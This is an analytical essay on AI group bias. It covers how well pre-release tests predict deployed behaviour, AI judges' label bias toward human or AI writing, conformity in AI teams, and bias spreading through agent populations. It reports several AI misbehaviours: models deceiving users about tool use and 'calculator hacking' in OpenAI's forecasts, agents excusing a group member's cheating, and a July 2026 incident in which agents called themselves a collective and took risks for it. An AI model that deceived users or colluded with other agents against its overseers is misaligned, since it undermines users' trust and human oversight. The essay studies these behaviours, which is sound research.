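A company that uses a model in nearly the same way as researchers tested it doesn't need to know why the model is biased to predict what it will do. If the model preferred its own CV summaries last month, it will probably do so this month, as long as the prompt and the kind of applicant stay the same. The cause matters when conditions change, for example if the company starts to label each summary as written by a person or by an AI. Last month's rate is compatible with three possibilities that predict different results. If the model prefers familiar wording, the bias should stay about as strong. If it favours AIs as a group, the bias should get stronger, and if it has learned to respect human authors, the bias could reverse.

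### How well do test results carry over?

The best evidence comes from OpenAI and concerns misbehaviour other than group bias. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the newer model's release, they compared these counts with those from its real conversations.

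When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For those kinds, the simulated conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is barely better than chance. Most experiments on group bias are more like the difficult prompts, because researchers design them to bring out the bias.

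Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast, for a behaviour called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

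Scores for social bias can also fail to carry over from one task to another. *BiAxisBias* (2026) reports that in 9 of 28 pairs of models, the less biased model became the more biased one when the task changed. With a fixed number of queries, spreading them widely gave an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 when they were concentrated.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents by predictive validity, the correlation between their rank on a test and their rank on tasks outside it. Measured tendencies have some predictive value. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a program predicts models' results on six realistic benchmarks. Adding the models' measured tendencies to information about their abilities improved its predictions on unfamiliar material by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

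Some behaviours are also more stable than others. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, models' results on an implicit-bias test were nearly identical in a new conversation, while their results on a sycophancy test were not reproducible at all. The sycophancy test was modelled on Asch's experiment, so conformity to peers may be especially hard to predict from a single measurement.

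### An AI judge comparing human and AI writing

If a publisher uses a model to choose between texts by people and texts by AIs, the four explanations lead to different forecasts and remedies.

| Explanation | Forecast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text mimicry | With labels, the judge repeats what people say about AI work in that genre. Without them, it favours wording that its training made familiar | Hide authorship to remove the label's effect, and change the training data to reduce the preference for familiar wording |
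| Prompted persona | The preference follows the role in the prompt, such as a defender of human authors | Describe the task and leave out the role |
| Norm conformity | The judge follows earlier verdicts in its prompt | Judge each pair in a new conversation |
| Group identification | The judge favours AI text in every genre, most strongly when labels identify it | Hide authorship and disguise the style, or change the training data |

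In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how labels affect literary judgement. They used 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and 13 models then chose the version that better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

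| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The models were even-handed without labels but strongly favoured whichever version was labelled as human. The bias was similar when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they were "an award-winning AI" and "a human". It also appeared when 14 models judged one another's writing.

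The models were biased against machine-made art, whereas group identification predicts a bias in its favour. Text mimicry fits the result better because people often disparage such art, although the models' bias was 2.5 times as large as people's. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the attitude in training, partly from the human preferences used to train them as assistants.

The label matters less when the judge can check the content. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models, including GPT-5.2, to evaluate comments that contained logical fallacies. People were more easily fooled when a comment was labelled as human-written, but the models' judgements stayed comparatively stable. A publisher therefore can't assume that a bias measured on fiction will also affect judgements of arguments.

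Hiding authorship would have helped the AI in the literary test, raising its share from 29.8% to 49.4%. It can't remove a preference for AI style. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time without any labels. True labels in the literary test multiplied the odds of choosing the AI's version by

(0.298 / 0.702) / (0.494 / 0.506) ≈ 0.43

If labels had the same effect on product descriptions, the 89% would fall only to about 78%. This estimate is rough at best, since attitudes to machine-written fiction may not extend to product descriptions.

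Disguising the style is also difficult. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing some words with synonyms reduced a judge's preference for its own answers. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both would sound like the judge, and the preference increased. They suggest that once the style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge favours the one it agrees with.

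Using a different model as the judge may not help human writers either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses Laurito and colleagues' data and finds that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, the publisher would do better to compare the model's choices with blind human ratings in each genre and retrain it where they differ. The publisher should still remove any note saying that the judge wrote a text, since Chae and colleagues found that such notes raise scores even when they are false.

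### A team whose AI members agree on a wrong answer

Now suppose a model works in a team, has the right answer, and sees seven colleagues agree on a wrong one. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models adopted the wrong answer 17.4% of the time when the colleagues were AIs and 11.8% when they were human. In 1,000 such cases, that is

1,000 × (0.174 − 0.118) = 56

more wrong answers adopted from AI colleagues than from human ones. The confidence interval puts the number between 34 and 78. This isn't 56 errors per 1,000 tasks, because a unanimous wrong majority may be rare. If it occurred in 1% of tasks that the model could have got right alone, there would be 56 extra errors per 100,000 of those tasks.

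The figure comes from open models with up to 72 billion weights that answered without reasoning. When the same models reasoned first, as newer models usually do, the gap fell to about 8 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. But a company may save money by sending routine questions to a smaller model that answers without reasoning, and the original figure is more relevant in that case.

Conformity also varies widely between models and questions. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models by telling them that several peers agreed on a wrong answer. On a broad multiple-choice test, the models switched from their own correct answer to the peers' wrong one 22.8% of the time on average, but individual models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. The average was 71.0% on questions of factual recall, where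 a model can't work out the answer. Models that were more accurate on the multiple-choice test conformed less, while size made no difference.

The most recent models still conform in some circumstances. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times, for example in a description of a café's soup. It then chose between the word it had used most often and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen the alternative.

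With ten participants, models chose the other word 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes used it themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never used but that gave the sentence much the same meaning, and zero for a word that changed the meaning. This suggests that a current model would rarely adopt a plainly wrong answer from its team but could easily be swayed on a matter of judgement. The participants weren't labelled as AI or human, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gap of 56 has shrunk or grown.

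If text mimicry causes the gap, the gap should vary by subject. People write that computers are good at arithmetic and bad at comforting the bereaved, so AI colleagues should have more influence on questions about arithmetic, and human colleagues on questions about bereavement. Removing the labels would then reduce the gap, as would asking the model to reason, since it could rely on its reasoning instead of the labels.

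If the bias comes from a prompted persona, the gap between how a model treats humans and other AIs would depend on the role the prompt assigns. The gap should shrink if the prompt makes the model an independent auditor instead of calling the AI participants "like you", and widen if it praises loyalty to the AI team. How the prompt describes the humans also matters, since Bajaj and Tiganj found that people described as experts swayed models far more than people described as friends.

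If the bias comes from norm conformity, a new AI member should defer to the other AIs when they have been deferring to one another, and the gap should disappear when they have often corrected one another. The best remedy would then be to collect every member's answer before anyone sees the others', as *LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends. The paper also recommends weighting answers by evidence and checking claimed identities independently, since anyone could exploit the bias by posing as an AI colleague.

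If the model identifies with other AIs as a group, the gap should appear on many subjects and in new conversations, and hiding the labels would fail if the model could recognise AI colleagues by their style. Reasoning might also fail, because the model could find reasons to agree with its group. Reasoning worked in the experiment, which is some evidence against strong identification in those models. If the gap did persist, the team would need an outside check on the model's answers, and the developers would need to change the training data.

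Remedies for conformity can have a cost. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that was wrong accepted a correct answer from its peers. A prompting method called Reflection helped models keep 7.9 more of every 100 correct answers on the multiple-choice test, but it made them reject correct advice in 15.3 more of every 100 cases in which they had been wrong. It therefore improves accuracy only if the model is right and its peers wrong at least

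15.3 / 7.9 ≈ 1.9

times as often as the reverse. In a competent team, a model that disagrees with everyone else is probably the one at fault.

All five methods that asked for an immediate answer involved this trade-off. Reasoning before answering avoided it on subjects where models could derive the answer, improving how often they kept correct answers by 7.2 points and how often they accepted correct advice by 9.6. On difficult science questions and factual recall, reasoning had the same trade-off.

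### A long-running population of agents

When a population of agents works together for months, each agent's choices become part of what the others see. A small bias can therefore grow or die out, depending on its cause.

| Explanation | Forecast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text mimicry | Agents treat named groups as they are treated in similar stories, so "rival teams" do worse than "shifts" | Use neutral names or none, and change the training data |
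| Prompted persona | Bias lasts as long as the prompts assign agents to groups | Remove group membership from the prompts |
| Norm conformity | The first rounds set the pattern, and newcomers adopt it | Set an even-handed norm early |
| Group identification | Bias returns after an even-handed start and follows agents into new tasks | Change the training data, and keep testing after deployment |

For arbitrary groups, Chen's results from reversing the observed norm favour norm conformity as the explanation, so an even-handed start is the most promising remedy. The even-handed rounds have to come early because the history's effect reached full size after two rounds in GPT-5.6 Luna and five in GPT-5.4, although it was still growing after ten in GPT-4.1 and o3.

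One generous act by a group member is unlikely to make agents treat the rest of the group better. Chen expected that it would if the member won a tournament and shared the prize with its group. But on all but the two smallest models, agents changed the points they gave to uninvolved members by at most 0.15 out of ten. Chen concludes that a single act changes an individual's reputation, while agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour.

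Agents also copy their group's response to misconduct. When a member cheated, nearly all agents on most models gave up a point to disavow it publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share that did so fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3. An operator should therefore monitor what the population tolerates as well as how it divides resources.

### From biased agents to a divided population

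Agents that start out even-handed may become biased if enough other agents already are. A mathematical model that Caticha and colleagues published in October 2026 helps predict when this will happen. Each simulated agent has a yes-or-no opinion on every issue and an estimate of how reliable every other agent is. At each step, one agent states its opinion on an issue, and another updates both its own opinion and its trust in the speaker.

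Suppose the listener thinks that the statement is true with probability *p* and that the speaker is unreliable with probability *u*. It would expect to hear the statement if the speaker is reliable and the statement true, or if the speaker is unreliable and the statement false:

Z = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*u*

With *p* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.3, Z is 0.62. The listener then adjusts its beliefs to make what it heard less surprising. It trusts the speaker more if *p* is above one half and less if *p* is below. It also moves its opinion towards speakers it trusts and away from those it distrusts.

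Caticha and colleagues then gave each agent one of two meaningless labels and made some agents biased. A biased agent converts *p* to standard deviations on a normal curve (0.8 becomes 0.84), adds *b* if the speaker shares its label or subtracts *b* if not, and converts the result back to a probability. With *b* = 1, a statement the agent would otherwise consider 80% likely to be true becomes 97% likely when it comes from its own group and 44% when it comes from the other. Since 44% is below one half, the agent loses trust in an outsider for saying something it agrees with.

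The researchers varied the strength of the bias and the share of biased agents, and found four outcomes.

| Bias in the population | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Very weak, or very rare | Two hostile camps form, unrelated to the labels |
| Moderate, in nearly all agents | The camps match the labels in both opinion and trust |
| Strong, in about half of the agents | Trust follows the labels but opinions do not |
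| Favours the other group, in many agents | Members of the same group distrust one another, and no stable camps form |

The strength of a bias and its prevalence have different effects. When every agent had a bias of 0.5, the correlation between opinions and labels was 0.60. When half of the agents had a bias of 1, it was only 0.03, because the unbiased agents' opinion camps did not line up with the labels. The correlation was still 0.03 after the simulation had run 2,000 times as long.

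A population can therefore split into hostile camps without any group bias, so a split alone is poor evidence of bias. The last outcome is also a reason not to correct bias by training agents to favour outsiders, since that could damage trust within groups.

Caticha and colleagues tested the update rule on the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave it records about two invented canal locks and asked which had opened first. They measured how much contrary evidence it took to change the model's answer, with and without a statement from another analyst. The analyst's statement moved the model's opinion in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 cases, and the rule for trust was nearly as accurate. But they tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting and outside a population.

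Caticha and colleagues suggest that models' preference for AI text could act as the bias *b* in a society of humans and AIs, which might then split into a human group and an AI group. Nobody has tested this. The preference would also have to affect whom models trust, and experiments with human and AI labels give mixed evidence on that.

### Shared identity or mutual exchange?

Agents in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI called themselves a collective and took risks for it, according to Caticha and colleagues and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Commentators have proposed two explanations. The agents may have come to see themselves as parts of a group, perhaps because each picked up the word "collective" from the others' messages, and then behaved as group members would. Or each agent may have helped the others because they might help it with its own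 task. Training that rewards agents for completing tasks could produce this kind of exchange without any attachment to a group.

Both could be true, and the word "collective" isn't evidence for either, since business partners who cooperate only for profit also say "we". Chen's experiments contain some evidence for each. Agents favoured strangers who shared their label, though they had no favour to return, but the stronger models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. When Chen offered agents a free move to another group, hardly any accepted, even when the other group was richer. Those who stayed said their own group had returned their support, which suggests exchange, although agents' stated reasons don't reliably explain their choices.

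A better test would make repayment impossible by having agents give help anonymously to partners they will never meet again. Agents that are trading favours should then stop helping, while agents that identify with the group should keep helping its members. The experiment should also have agents choose between an outsider who can repay a favour and a member who can't. An agent that identifies with the group should prefer the member, and one that is trading favours should prefer the outsider.

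Experimenters could also vary the group's name by running the same task with messages that refer to "the collective" in one version and "other agents" in another, keeping the opportunities for repayment the same. If agents take more risks for one another in the first version, the name affects their behaviour. The effect could still come from a prompted persona, so the experimenters would need to check whether the agents still take risks for one another on a new task, in a new conversation without the name.

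The incident records could also help. If identity was the cause, an agent's use of group language should predict how much it later helped, even after investigators account for the help it had received. If exchange was the cause, the help received should be the better predictor. If the cause was norm conformity, meaning that agents helped because they had seen others do so, then seeing others help should predict an agent's behaviour even if it had received no help itself.

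These readings imply different behaviour. An agent that trades favours should cooperate with a person who has something to offer and may abandon another AI that doesn't, whereas an agent that identifies with a group of AIs should keep helping its members even when a person offers it more.
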